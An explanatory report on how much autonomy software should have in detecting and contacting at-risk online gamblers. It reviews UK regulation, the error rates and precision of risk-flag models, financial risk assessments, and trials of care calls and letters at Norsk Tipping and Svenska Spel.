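# How much autonomy automated systems should have when contacting vulnerable consumers

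## The choice between automatic and staff-led contact

Many online gambling companies, banks and lenders now use software to search detailed records of their customers' activity for signs of harm. When the software finds them, the company can, for example, have an employee read the alert and telephone the customer, or let the software send a message by itself within seconds. The question of how much the software should do alone applies to any business with vulnerable customers, but most of the evidence comes from online gambling, because every deposit and bet is recorded.

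Suppose a man loses £2,000 at an online casino between midnight and 3 a.m. and then makes his sixth deposit of the night. A system run by the operator (the company that holds the gambling licence) flags his account because his behaviour resembles that of people who come to harm. The staff who handle these flags start work at 8 a.m. If only staff may contact customers, no one reads the flag for five hours, and he may lose much more in that time. If the system may draft a message but a person must approve it, the delay is the same. If the system may send a prepared message on its own, he can read it at 3:01 a.m., but he can also close it and deposit again. If an AI system may hold a conversation with him, it can respond to what he writes, but no employee is there to notice a bad answer.

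The Gambling Commission's *customer interaction and social responsibility failings*, a set of enforcement cases from the regulator for Great Britain, describes a customer who lost £16,500 in a session of more than seven hours. During the session, the operator contacted the customer only to confirm that a new payment card was theirs. In guidance that has since been replaced, the Commission told operators to aim to minimise the risk of harm to customers "whatever time of day they play".

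### Vulnerable, at risk, problem gambling

A vulnerable consumer is someone whose circumstances or condition make harm from a product more likely or more serious. The Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2023) defines a customer in a vulnerable situation as somebody whose personal circumstances make them "especially susceptible to detriment", particularly where a business does not take appropriate care. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* (2021), written for British financial firms, uses nearly the same definition. The Financial Conduct Authority treats vulnerability as a spectrum of risk that includes every customer. In its survey of October 2020, during the pandemic, 53 percent of adults had at least one characteristic of vulnerability, such as poor health, a recent life event or little capacity to absorb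 a financial shock.

The Gambling Commission describes vulnerability as permanent, temporary or intermittent, and notes that vulnerability from life events such as bereavement, divorce or job loss is often temporary. A note about vulnerability on a customer's account may therefore become outdated, and a customer without one may become vulnerable at any time. The regulator expects operators to act on the information they have, but not to screen every customer for every such factor.

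An at-risk customer, by contrast, is one whose behaviour points to possible harm, such as rapid deposits, cancelled withdrawals or play through the night, even if the operator knows nothing about their life. A recently widowed woman who still bets £5 a week is vulnerable, but nothing in her betting would raise a flag. Harris Hagan, a law firm that specialises in gambling, objected that the Commission sometimes treats the two ideas as distinct and sometimes as the same, and that its guidance does not match particular actions to particular signs. The 2023 guidance does give example actions for several kinds of vulnerability, including closer monitoring, limits and closing the account, but for most of them it does not say whether a person or a system should make the contact.

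Problem gambling is a narrower term, and researchers commonly measure it with the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). The questionnaire has nine items, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total of 0 to 27. A score of 1 or 2 means low risk, and 3 to 7 means moderate risk. A score of 8 or more means problem gambling, where the person will have suffered adverse consequences and may have lost control. In the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* for 2025, 2.4 percent of adults, about 1.3 million people, scored 8 or more. The share was 4.0 percent among adults who had gambled in the past year and 10.4 percent among past-year gamblers aged 18 to 24.

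These figures depend on the survey method. Online surveys produce higher scores than face-to-face interviews, and according to research for the Gambling Commission, much of the gap arises because interviews understate the problem. The score also does not capture all harm. Earlier research for the Commission suggested that some people who score 0 to 2 suffer severe consequences, such as the breakdown of a relationship.

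An operator cannot see its customers' PGSI scores, so its system has to infer trouble from records of deposits and bets. Errors in those inferences matter a great deal when only about one gambler in 25 scores 8 or more, although the share is at least five times as high among people who play online slots or casino games. Operators also have a reason to make contact first, because only 47.3 percent of gamblers who scored 8 or more had sought support for their gambling.

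### Four stages, each open to automation

A company that responds to a customer in trouble has to detect the signs, decide what to do, contact the customer, and follow up to see whether anything changed. The idea of automating such stages separately comes from engineering research. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. Each function can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate different functions to different degrees.

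In customer protection, detection corresponds to the model's functions of acquiring and analysing data, the decision to selecting an action, and the contact to carrying it out. Follow-up has no separate function in the model and is treated as a second round of acquiring and analysing, using data on what the customer did after the contact. The Gambling Commission made follow-up a separate step when it proposed that operators should identify, interact or act, and evaluate.

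An operator can automate any one of these stages and leave the rest to people. A system can search every account overnight while staff make all the decisions and calls. Alternatively, staff can identify the customer and decide on contact while the system sends the message. For example, an employee who learns in a chat that a customer's wife has just died can decide that he should hear from the company and enter a code that triggers a prepared letter. After a human call, the system can compare the customer's deposits in the months before and after, and return the account to staff if nothing has changed.

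The stages can also fail separately, as in two cases that a more accurate risk flag would not have fixed. The Gambling Commission's 2023 guidance describes a customer who told an operator about a struggle with gambling and a recent bereavement. The operator had the information it needed but made no decision based on it, and kept offering the customer bonuses. In the case of the £16,500 session, the only safer gambling contact in a 12-week relationship was an email with three questions. The customer replied "I am fine, please don't deactivate my account", and the operator neither challenged the answer nor followed it up. The customer eventually self-excluded by asking the operator to bar them from gambling.

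Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging how much to automate at each stage first by the consequences for the people who work with the system, and then by the reliability of the automation and the harm its decisions and actions could cause. They also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and this applies to staff approval of automated messages. An employee who approves several hundred drafted messages in a shift does a different job from one who studies twenty accounts and writes to each customer, and may give each customer far less thought.

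### Four arrangements

In practice, there are four arrangements to choose from. An automated system can flag consumers in all of them, but they differ in what happens next.

| Arrangement | Who decides on the contact | Who makes the contact | Part left to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-led contact | A person, working from a ranked or flagged list | A person | Everything after the flag |
| Staff-approved contact | The system proposes, a person approves | The system or a person, with wording that the system proposed | A check of each contact before it goes out |
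| Automatic contact | The system, by rules that people set in advance | The system, with a prepared message | Review afterwards, if any |
| Automated conversation | The system, or the customer by starting to write | An AI system that chooses its own replies | Review afterwards, or taking over when the case requires it |

*Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the gambling software company Playtech and City, University of London, distinguishes between AI as "decision-maker or decision-informer". These terms separate staff-led from automatic contact well enough, but they group prepared messages sent automatically with automated conversation. People can write and test a prepared message months before any customer receives it, whereas in an automated conversation the customer may be the first person to read a sentence.

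Contacting a customer also differs from restricting an account, because the customer can ignore a message and carry on gambling but cannot ignore a deposit limit or a block on play. In one of the Gambling Commission's enforcement cases, an online bingo customer triggered 56 automatic pop-up messages about safer gambling and 13 further messages during play, and could still continue without restriction.

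The system can handle the restriction without also handling the conversation. At 3 a.m. it could impose a reversible block that stays in force until a person has reviewed the case, and a member of staff could contact the man at 8 a.m. He would lose no more money with that operator overnight, and his first real conversation about it would be with a person. If the flag was wrong, a customer who could afford his losses would have lost five hours of play, and the company would owe him an explanation. British rules already require operators to automate their response to strong signs of harm, and the Gambling Commission requires a manual review of how the process worked in each customer's case.

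### How operators divide the work now

The Gambling Commission's *Online operator customer interactions* is the broadest official count of customer interactions in Great Britain. It covers the largest licensed operators, which hold about 80 percent of the online market. An interaction is a case where an operator identified a customer who might be experiencing harm and acted to reduce it. The operators reported 13,319,316 interactions for 2024 to 2025. Of these, 94 percent were indirect and 6 percent direct, a split that has barely changed in three years.

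The count comes without a definition of "indirect", which may not mean "automatic". An email that an employee wrote might well count as indirect. Even at 6 percent of the total, direct interactions number roughly 800,000 a year, and the Gambling Commission collects no data on the quality or effect of any of them.

Accounts of how companies divide this work between software and staff come mostly from the companies themselves, and they tend to describe a system that ranks customers and staff who act on the rankings. Paula Murphy, commercial director of Mindway AI, which sells a detection system called GameScanner, told the Romanian outlet Golazo in a sponsored interview that the system monitors 16.5 million active players a day. She said it is trained to reproduce psychologists' assessments of gambling behaviour and sorts players by risk so that analysts know which cases to take first. She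 also said that no human team could review that many players by hand.

The American operator Fanatics Sportsbook describes a similar division between software and staff. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling*, the company uses a risk score from the supplier Neccton that rises when, for example, a customer often cancels withdrawals or repeatedly has insufficient funds. Staff then review the account and may contact or suspend the customer. Anthony D'Angelo, the company's head of responsible gaming, said the AI does not diagnose addiction or act autonomously. Fanatics also uses language models to search customers' messages for signs of distress, and passes what they find to specialists.

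Entain, a large international operator, reported for 2025 that its monitoring tool ARC tracks customers' activity for risk factors. The company says that it imposes controls such as financial limits and time-outs when it identifies a problem, and that customers at the highest risk "may undergo a further manual review", which could lead to a conversation with a specialised team. Entain does not say how many customers reach that team. It states that an outside firm, EPIC Global Solutions, assessed 225 customer calls over a year and gave them an average quality score of 100 percent. EPIC also trains Entain's customer protection staff, and with an average of 100 percent, the scores do not show whether some calls were better than others.

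Automatic messages on a gambling site often run alongside staff contact. An undated iGamingCapital article describes how LeoVegas began showing individual safer gambling messages in the part of its site that normally advertises games and campaigns. The tone ranges from informative to persuasive, depending on the customer's risk profile. Staff already contacted at-risk customers by telephone, email and live chat, and the company presented the automatic messages as a way to reach more people, and earlier.

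Norsk Tipping, Norway's state-owned gambling company, relies much more visibly on the telephone, making "care calls" to customers who show signs of risk. *Care calls* (2026), the company's summary of a conference presentation, reports that the practice began in 2016 and that thousands of players receive a call each year. The company also claims that a high proportion of these calls end with the player taking action, but this needs checking against independent measurements.

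Automated conversation so far has a clearer role in sales. Entain launched SportingBOT in Brazil, a generative AI chatbot that serves as a personal betting assistant and uses live odds and the terms of current promotions.

These operators all earn money from the gambling that their contacts are supposed to reduce. UK ministers had this conflict in view when they promised in *High stakes* (2023) not to let operators put commercial objectives ahead of customers' wellbeing. Zahra Shakeri, a public health researcher at the University of Toronto, told the Washington Examiner that models built to detect risky behaviour could also identify the customers who respond most readily to promotions. Murphy told Golazo that 99 percent of the operators who come to Mindway AI do so to meet a regulatory requirement.

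## How reliable the risk flag is

The system calculates a risk flag from records the operator already holds, such as the time and amount of every deposit, withdrawal and bet. It condenses these records into features, numbers that describe behaviour over a period, for example deposits per active day or the share of play at night. To build the model, developers label each past customer "in trouble" or "not in trouble", based on some separate sign of harm. The model learns which combinations of features go with which label, then gives every current customer a score. The system flags the account if the score passes a threshold that people at the operator or its supplier have set.

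### What goes into the model

*The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025) describes 65 kinds of feature in the academic literature. They fall into five groups: betting, payments, engagement (when, how often and how broadly a customer gambles), use of safer gambling tools, and profile details such as the registration date. Some models use fewer than ten features and others more than 100.

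Many of these features have little to do with how much a customer spends. The review *Behavioural Tracking and Profiling Studies Involving Objective Data Derived from Online Operators* lists cancelled withdrawals, the time of day, the range of games and certain requests to the operator among the signs that distinguish higher-risk groups. *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, a study of online casino players, tried to measure loss chasing, or gambling on to win back losses. It used the percentage of a player's sessions that ended with the account almost empty, and frequent deposits within a session. The man who makes his sixth deposit at 3 a.m. would probably score high on both.

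The data also leave out much about a customer's circumstances. Ghaharian and colleagues point out that two customers with identical records can face very different risks, because a loss that one can easily afford may leave the other unable to pay the rent. Long hours of play may be a harmless hobby for one person and a way of coping with distress for another. Operators cannot collect most of this information, and a better algorithm would not provide it.

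### Three kinds of label

Self-exclusion is the easiest label to obtain because every operator already records it. It identifies people who recognised a problem and acted on it. Customers in equal trouble who never self-excluded are labelled "not in trouble" in the training data, so the model learns not to flag similar customers. Murch, French and Kairouz (2025), in *Online Gamblers’ Preferences for Performance and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, note that self-exclusion may capture only a small portion of the people who experience harm. Sector experts suspected that this label was the cause when Percy and colleagues' model rated customers who play almost exclusively at night as less risky than those who do somewhat less of their playing at night.

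Researchers using the PGSI ask customers directly about harm and link the answers to their accounts. This brings the label closer to what the operator wants to know, but it covers only customers who agree to answer, and they may answer carelessly or play down their losses. The questionnaire also asks about the past year, while the online casino study drew its features from the 30 days before each player answered. The PGSI covers all of a person's gambling, so a customer can score 8 or more because of losses at another company, which the operator cannot see.

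Mindway AI's GameScanner uses psychologists' ratings as its label. An expert may recognise a harmful pattern before the customer admits to it. But a psychologist who works only from account records doesn't know about the customer's debts or bereavements, and a model that reproduces the ratings perfectly will miss whatever the psychologist missed. Accuracy against these ratings measures agreement with the psychologists, so someone still has to check whether the customers they flagged were in trouble.

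### Error rates in published tests

Two rates describe how well a flag works. The true positive rate is the share of customers in trouble whom the system flags, and the true negative rate is the share of customers not in trouble whom it leaves unflagged. An operator needs both, since a system that flagged everyone would have a perfect true positive rate but a true negative rate of zero.

In 2021, Percy and colleagues published true positive and true negative rates for two online gambling operators. They used self-exclusion as the label and a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. At an operator focused on slots, the true positive rate was 65 to 67 percent, depending on the customers' gender, and the true negative rate was 94 to 95 percent. At a bingo operator, the model flagged only 46.5 percent of the men who self-excluded and 53.7 percent of the women, with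 true negative rates of 97 to 98 percent. Commercial systems may have improved since 2021.

Models trained on PGSI answers have found more of the people in trouble, but they have also raised many more false flags. In *30-Month revalidation to determine the temporal stability of machine learning models*, Murch, Kairouz and French (2023) retested two models 30 months after their first validation. Murch's summary of the two validations reports that random forests correctly identified 81.94 percent of users who scored 8 or more in 2019 and 81.88 percent in 2022. They correctly classified 72.20 percent of users with lower scores in 2019 and 73.94 percent in 2022.

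Heirene (2026) tested models on sports and race betting sites, again with PGSI scores as the label. Models that used only behavioural data reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen high-risk customer above a randomly chosen lower-risk one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Thirty days of data worked about as well as six months, so an operator does not need a long history to score a new customer. Adding customers' survey answers raised the AUROC to between 0.76 and 0.85. Most of the gain came from how many gambling accounts a person held and how satisfied they were with their gambling, both of which an operator could ask about.

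Companies usually advertise a single figure for accuracy, the share of all customers whom the system classifies correctly. Ghaharian and colleagues collected claims of more than 80 percent from the supplier Sustainable Interaction, 87 percent from Mindway AI and over 90 percent from Entain. No independent body has reviewed these figures, and the companies may define risk differently or test on different groups of customers. A poor model can also have high accuracy. If 10 percent of customers have a problem, a system that never flags anyone is 90 percent accurate. In Percy and colleagues' results for the bingo operator, the model missed more than half of the men who self-excluded, yet its accuracy for men was 88.5 percent.

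Ghaharian and colleagues propose that the sector test all systems on shared datasets, as other branches of machine learning do. No such benchmark exists yet, and they warn that operators may meanwhile choose a system because it is cheap and easy to install.

### An illustration with 100,000 customers

Even a system with good error rates can produce mostly false flags when few customers are in trouble. Suppose an operator has 100,000 customers, of whom 3,000 are in trouble, and its system has a true positive rate of 66 percent and a true negative rate of 95 percent, close to the results at the slots operator. The system finds 1,980 of the 3,000 and misses 1,020. It also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 97,000 customers, or 4,850 people. Staff therefore receive 6,830 flags, of which 29 percent are correct, a share called precision.

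Now suppose that only 1,000 of the 100,000 are in trouble. The same system finds 660 of them and wrongly flags 4,950 others, so precision falls to about 12 percent because there are fewer people to find. Precision could be much higher at an online casino. Ghaharian and colleagues cite an estimate that about 16 percent of people who gamble on online casino games or slots have a gambling problem. If 16,000 of 100,000 customers were in trouble, the system would find 10,560 of them and wrongly flag 4,200 others, for a precision of 72 percent.

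An operator that offers both a lottery and a casino may therefore need to treat the same score differently for each product. It should also be wary of precision figures from a supplier's test data. In Percy and colleagues' sample from the slots operator, 24.4 percent of the men had self-excluded, and the published rates imply that about 81 percent of the flags for men would have been right. At an operator where 3 percent of customers are in trouble, most of the same model's flags would be false.

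The example also assumes that the label is correct. If the model learned from self-exclusions, some of the 4,850 "wrongly flagged" customers may be in trouble even though they never asked to be barred. The operator cannot tell how many without asking them.

### Moving the threshold

Lowering the threshold identifies more customers in trouble, but it also flags more who are not. The table applies three pairs of rates to the 100,000 customers, again with 3,000 in trouble. The rates are close to those published for men at the bingo operator, for the slots operator, and for the models in Murch's summary. Because they come from different models with different labels, they show the direction of the trade-off but not its exact shape for any one system.

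| Threshold | True positive rate | True negative rate | Found | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 46% | 98% | 1,380 | 1,620 | 1,940 | 42% |
| Middle | 66% | 95% | 1,980 | 1,020 | 4,850 | 29% |
| Low | 82% | 74% | 2,460 | 540 | 25,220 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle identifies 600 more people in trouble and adds about five false flags for each of them. Lowering it from middle to low identifies another 480 and adds about 42 false flags for each. A system that shows a short on-screen message could use the low threshold, but a team that telephones every flagged customer could not, because it would have to call more than a quarter of the customer base. An operator can also apply several thresholds to one score, with a low one for messages and a high one for calls. Where to set them depends on how much harm a missed customer and a false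 flag each cause.

Gamblers seem willing to accept many false flags, at least in the abstract. Murch and colleagues showed 107 Canadian online gamblers charts of 36 hypothetical detection tools and asked whether each was good enough to use in the real world. Their answers implied a minimum true positive rate of 73.71 percent and a minimum true negative rate of 69.39 percent. The random forests in Murch's summary meet both standards, while Percy and colleagues' models fall short on the true positive rate. But Murch and colleagues deliberately didn't show participants how common gambling problems are. Among the 100,000 customers, a tool that just met both standards would wrongly flag about 29,700 people, and only 7 percent of its flags would be correct. Participants might have accepted fewer false flags if they had seen those numbers.

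### Differences between groups and over time

A system can perform acceptably overall and still work worse for some customers. At the bingo operator that Percy and colleagues studied, the true positive rate was 7.2 percentage points lower for men than for women, well beyond the researchers' 2-point tolerance. Men made up only 10.4 percent of the training data, which may be part of the reason.

The researchers first tried giving the model each customer's gender, but this narrowed the gap only by making the results worse for women. They then trained three separate models, on women, on men and on customers who had not stated a gender. They ran every customer through all three and kept the highest risk rating, so the operator did not have to ask anyone for their gender. This cut the gap by 44 percent to 4.0 points, which is still twice the tolerance, and slightly reduced overall accuracy.

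Age may be harder to deal with. It was among the most predictive variables in Heirene's study, and gambling problems are more common in some age groups. Murch and colleagues say their 2024 work showed that this link can undermine models based on financial transactions. If a model relies heavily on age, a 50-year-old in serious trouble may score lower than a 22-year-old with the same betting record. The Canadian participants rated tools as less fair if they worked worse for either older or younger people. Operators can check for this because they must verify their customers' ages. Checking by ethnicity is much harder, and the operators in Percy and colleagues' study did not collect that information.

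The rates in Murch's summary barely changed between 2019 and 2022, which is encouraging for operators that cannot retrain a model every few months. But Ajhari, Aji and colleagues (2026) warn that changes in customers' behaviour can make a detection model less reliable if nobody updates it, though their review, *Online Gambling Detection Systems*, mainly covers the detection of illegal gambling sites. Ghaharian and colleagues add that models do not transfer well between brands, so a good result at one operator is weak evidence that a model will work at another.

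### Adding outside financial data

A gambling operator can see that a customer has deposited £5,000 but usually cannot see whether he has stopped paying his mortgage. LBC's *High-spending online gamblers to face financial risk assessments* reports that British operators already had to run basic checks of public data, such as bankruptcy records, on customers who deposited more than £500 in a month, a threshold later cut to £150. In July 2026 the Gambling Commission confirmed a more detailed check for high spenders, called the financial risk assessment. Rhodes (2026), the Commission's director of major policy projects and evaluation, set out the plan in *Financial risk assessments update*.

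When a customer's net deposits pass a threshold, the gambling operator obtains an assessment from a credit reference agency, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing and repayments. The operator receives an overall rating and information on defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears, and whether the customer has a debt management plan. The assessment does not cover income or estimate what the customer can afford. It does not affect their credit score, and they can continue gambling.

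| Stage | Customers aged 25 or over | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, largest operators only | More than £5,000 in 24 hours | More than £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final stage | More than £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | More than £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

The Commission has not yet set the thresholds for the stages in between. *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission named the groups that will work on the assessments and said it would confirm the timeline for the first stage at the end of the year. The man who lost £2,000 between midnight and 3 a.m. would trigger a check in the final stage but not in the first, if those losses were his only net deposits that day.

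The Commission tested the idea in a pilot with some of the largest online operators. *Financial risk assessments pilot* (Rhodes, 2025) reported about 1.7 million assessments on roughly 860,000 accounts in the pilot's second stage. The agencies could complete 97 percent of these assessments without asking the customer for documents. The Commission expects fewer than 3 percent of all accounts to need an assessment, and fewer than one in 1,000 to need one that can't be completed without the customer's documents.

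The 97 percent figure measures how often an agency could match a customer and return a result, not how often the result was right. About 3 percent of assessments in the second stage concerned customers with "thin files", who had little credit history and nothing negative in it. The Commission treats these customers as showing no financial risk, but a customer who has gambled away his savings without borrowing would also have nothing negative on file. Customers under 25 were harder to match than older ones, although their age group has the highest rate of problem gambling.

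The agencies also disagree with one another. In the Racing Post's *Affordability check results cannot be trusted, Gambling Commission told*, the Betting and Gaming Council, which represents the industry, said that agencies had returned different results for the same person and that companies could not trust the results enough. The Council's members stand to lose revenue from the checks, but the Commission accepts that differences exist. Rhodes argues that they most likely reflect an underestimate of a customer's difficulties, or delays in adding and removing records. If she is right, companies can be more confident in a result that shows financial difficulties than in one that shows none.

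The pilot supports the case for looking at such data. High spenders were two to four times as likely as comparable consumers to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have had a default in the past 12 months. These figures do not show that gambling caused the debts. The pilot also did not test whether acting on an assessment helps anyone. *Financial risk assessments pilot* (Rhodes, 2026) states that no operator took action against or for a customer on the basis of one. The Commission says that operators should weigh an assessment alongside everything else they know about the customer. During the early stages, it will not penalise an operator for failing to act on an assessment if the operator meets its existing duties.

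### What a flag can justify by itself

In the example with 3,000 customers in trouble, a flag raises the chance that a customer is one of them from 3 percent to 29 percent. This is a good reason for an employee to look at that account before others. It can also justify a prepared message, if the message makes sense to the seven in ten recipients who are not in trouble. The message could say, "You have deposited six times since midnight. Would you like to set a limit?" The number of deposits comes from the account record, so it is correct even if the model is wrong about the customer. A message that said "We think you have a gambling problem" would be wrong for most recipients.

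For the same reason, a flag alone is too weak to justify closing an account or imposing a lasting limit. Percy and colleagues also recommend involving a person when an automated decision, such as closing an account, could materially affect the customer, because the system may lack context. A temporary restriction is easier to defend when it also rests on recorded events, such as heavy losses and repeated deposits in the same night. The operator can tell the customer what those events were and check them afterwards.

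The absence of a flag justifies even less. In the example, 1,020 of the 93,170 customers the system does not flag are in trouble. If a customer tells an employee in a chat that he cannot stop gambling, the employee should be able to act at once, whatever the customer's score.

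## What calls, letters and automatic messages achieve

A good flag helps an operator decide which customers to look at first, but it doesn't show whether contacting them will change anything. The best evidence on this comes from Norsk Tipping, the Norwegian state-owned company that makes care calls. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) analysed a randomised trial there. The trial included 3,009 of the 10,000 customers who had lost the most money over the previous 12 months, a group that made up the top 0.5 percent. The researchers sorted the 3,009 into groups of three people of the same sex, with similar ages and losses. In each group, one person was randomly assigned to get a telephone call, one a letter and one no contact, so each arm had 1,003 customers.

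### A six-minute call

The employees who made the calls had trained in motivational interviewing, a style of conversation in which the caller asks open questions and encourages the person to give their own reasons for changing. They began by telling the customer that Norsk Tipping was contacting those who had lost the most money in the past year, "and you are one of them". If the customer had time to talk, the employee asked him to estimate how much he had won or lost that year and offered to tell him the real figure. They then discussed his gambling habits and steps such as setting a limit or taking a break, which the employee could help him set up during the call. The calls lasted 1 to 45 minutes and averaged 6.

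Callers had good reason to ask gamblers to estimate their losses first, because heavy gamblers often do not know how much they have lost. In *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator*, Auer and Griffiths (2022) describe their earlier study comparing 1,335 Norwegian gamblers' estimates with their account records, in which the people with the highest losses gave the least reliable estimates. The paper also cites a Canadian study in which gamblers who had underestimated their losses went on to bet less and lose less.

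The letter covered the same topics as the call, as far as a letter could. It explained why the customer was receiving it, gave figures for his gambling, included questions to make him reflect, and described what he could do if he wanted to change.

The researchers measured theoretical loss, which is the amount staked multiplied by the share that the house expects to keep. If a customer stakes 10,000 kroner on a game that pays back 90 percent on average, his theoretical loss is 1,000 kroner, whether he wins or loses. Luck doesn't affect this measure, so a fall means that the customer bet less or moved to games with a smaller house share.

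*Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) followed the customers for 12 months. Among those who received the call or letter as planned, theoretical loss fell by 30 percent in the telephone group and 13 percent in the letter group. It fell by 7 percent in the group that the company did not contact. The call therefore reduced theoretical loss by about 23 percentage points more than no contact, and the letter by about 6 points more.

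The call's effect lasted much better than the letter's. Auer and Griffiths report results after the first 12 weeks of 29 percent for calls, 15 percent for letters and 3 percent for no contact. Over the rest of the year, the call's advantage over no contact shrank only from 26 points to 23, while the letter's halved from 12 points to 6. Norsk Tipping also made follow-up calls to some customers, but these helped only those who had said in the first call that they would like another.

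More than 93 percent of the customers in the trial were still with Norsk Tipping a year later, and Jonsson told Science Norway that he had expected more of them to quit. This may somewhat reassure an operator that fears losing customers, but calls still cost it money. A customer's theoretical loss is also the operator's expected revenue, so when it falls by 30 percent, the operator can expect 30 percent less revenue from some of the people who lose the most.

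### The customers who did not answer

Reach is the share of attempted contacts that get through to the customer. Staff completed calls with 633 of the 1,003 customers in the telephone group, a reach of 63 percent. In the letter group, 964 letters, or 96 percent, did not come back. The letter's true reach was probably lower, but the researchers could not tell how many customers opened and understood it.

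The results of 30, 13 and 7 percent come from a per-protocol analysis, which here covers only the 596 matched trios in which both the call and the letter got through. When a customer did not answer the telephone, the researchers dropped the whole trio. This kept the three groups alike in sex, age and past losses, but everyone left in the telephone group had answered a call from a gambling company, while the other two groups still included people who would not have. If people who answer such calls are also more open to change, the per-protocol figures overstate the effect of the call.

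An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by counting everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not the contact reached them. In this analysis, calls and letters each did significantly better than no contact. The researchers report a significant advantage of calls over letters only for the per-protocol sample.

By a rough calculation, counting the people who don't answer reduces the call's advantage over the letter from a factor of almost 4 to 2.5. Suppose that a call lowers theoretical loss by 23 points for people who answer and does nothing for the rest. Its average effect across everyone the company tries to call is then about 14.5 points. On the same assumption, the letter's effect is just under 6 points.

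An operator can call again at other times to reach more people, or it can send a letter to everyone who doesn't answer. Sending letters is cheap and has some support from the trial, although the researchers did not test letters on people who had already ignored a call.

### Casino players and lottery players

Calls worked better than letters for some kinds of gambler, but not all. Jonsson and colleagues sorted customers into six types by the games they played most in the 12 weeks before the contact. Heavy casino players and people who mixed lotteries with other games cut back more after a call than after a letter. Heavy players of video lottery terminals, which resemble slot machines, also did better with a call in the first months. Heavy sports bettors who received a call started out level with those who received a letter, but only those who received a call kept cutting back. Heavy lottery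 players did about equally well with either.

The callers also rated each customer's readiness to change at the end of the conversation. They judged 58 percent of the heavy casino players to be motivated, compared with 38 percent of the heavy sports bettors and 26 percent of the heavy lottery players. The researchers suggest that lottery players may have less severe problems and so less reason to cut down. An operator short of staff could use these differences to decide which customers to call and which to write to.

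An automated system should be cautious about using these differences between types of player, because the evidence for them is thin. When the researchers compared the types within the telephone group, even the largest gap, between casino and lottery players, could have arisen by chance. Some types also had few players. The comparison of calls and letters, for example, included only 137 video lottery players. The researchers call the findings preliminary.

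### Calls at Svenska Spel

Svenska Spel, Sweden's state-owned gambling operator, makes similar calls but has not tested them in a randomised trial. In *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues (2024) argued that it would be ethically doubtful not to call people whose gambling was so risky. They instead compared 1,420 customers who completed a call between September 2019 and April 2020 with 1,504 who did not answer after three attempts. The company had chosen all of them because they had lost more than about €9,000 in a year (or about €900 in a month if they were under 25) or because a self-test had indicated a high risk of a gambling problem.

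In the four weeks after the call, 10 percent of the customers who talked to staff set a new or lower limit, compared with 5 percent of those who did not answer. Self-exclusion was also more common among those who talked to staff, at 11 percent compared with 8 percent. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, losses and games played. Eighteen percent of those who talked to staff stopped gambling with Svenska Spel, compared with 15 percent of those who did not answer, but this difference could be due to chance.

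Average theoretical loss fell by about 25 percent among the Swedish customers who talked and by about 19 percent among those who never picked up. This difference of about 6 points is far smaller than the 23-point difference at Norsk Tipping, but the two are not directly comparable. The Swedish customers had been losing more per month before the contact, were 15 years younger on average, and were followed for only four weeks.

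The Swedish comparison is also weaker, partly because customers sorted themselves into the groups by answering the telephone or not. Those who answered were slightly older, more often men, and had lost more in the previous month. The researchers could adjust for these differences, but not for unmeasured ones, such as whether a customer was already worried about their gambling. A worried customer might be more likely to take the call, and also more likely to cut down without it.

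Second, the researchers left out 241 customers who answered but did not want to talk, about one in seven of those who picked up. The intervention group therefore contains only people willing to discuss their gambling, while the comparison group still includes people who would have refused. This probably makes the calls look more effective than they were. In a randomised trial with an intention-to-treat analysis, people who refuse the call stay in their assigned group, and their outcomes count towards its results.

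The Swedish figures are more useful as a guide to what a calling team can do. Of the 3,562 customers on the list, 40 percent completed a call. Another 334 had no adequate contact details, a problem an operator can fix more easily than people's reluctance to talk. Two to three full-time employees made the calls, according to the study's protocol, *Responsible Gambling Telephone Intervention to High-Risk Gamblers by a State-Owned Gambling Operator*. At the study's pace, the same team would need about 15 months to work through the 6,830 flagged customers in the earlier illustration.

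### Falls that happen without any contact

In both studies, people who spoke to no one also gambled less afterwards. The main reason is regression to the mean. A customer might lose £400 in an average month, but £100 in some months and £1,000 in others. If the operator notices him in a £1,000 month and calls him, his losses the next month will probably be closer to his average. If they fall to £400, the operator sees a 60 percent drop and credits the call, although the same drop would have happened without it.

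The effect is largest when an operator picks customers because of a short and unusual period, which is what a risk flag is meant to catch. *Mandatory verses voluntary self-tests for new online casino customers* (Jonsson, Lakew and Lindner, 2025) provides an example. The study covered new Svenska Spel customers who had played casino games on at least three days, including one in the week before the trial began. In the group that received no message, average theoretical loss halved within four weeks, from 623 to 309 Swedish kronor.

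| Customers who received no contact | How the company or researchers chose them | Period after selection | Fall in theoretical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norsk Tipping, no-contact group | Highest losses over a full year | 12 months | 7% |
| Svenska Spel, customers who did not answer | Mostly heavy losses over a year or a month | 4 weeks | 19% |
| Svenska Spel, new casino players | Recent casino play | 4 weeks | 50% |

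These falls also have causes other than regression to the mean. Some new customers try a casino for a few weeks and lose interest, and the Swedish calls continued into the first months of the pandemic, which disrupted the gambling market. An operator that only compares its customers before and after a contact will attribute the whole fall to the contact. In the trial with new casino players, one group had to take a self-test before they could play, and their theoretical loss fell by 58 percent. That would have looked like a remarkable success on its own, but when the researchers compared the group with the others, they found no effect on gambling.

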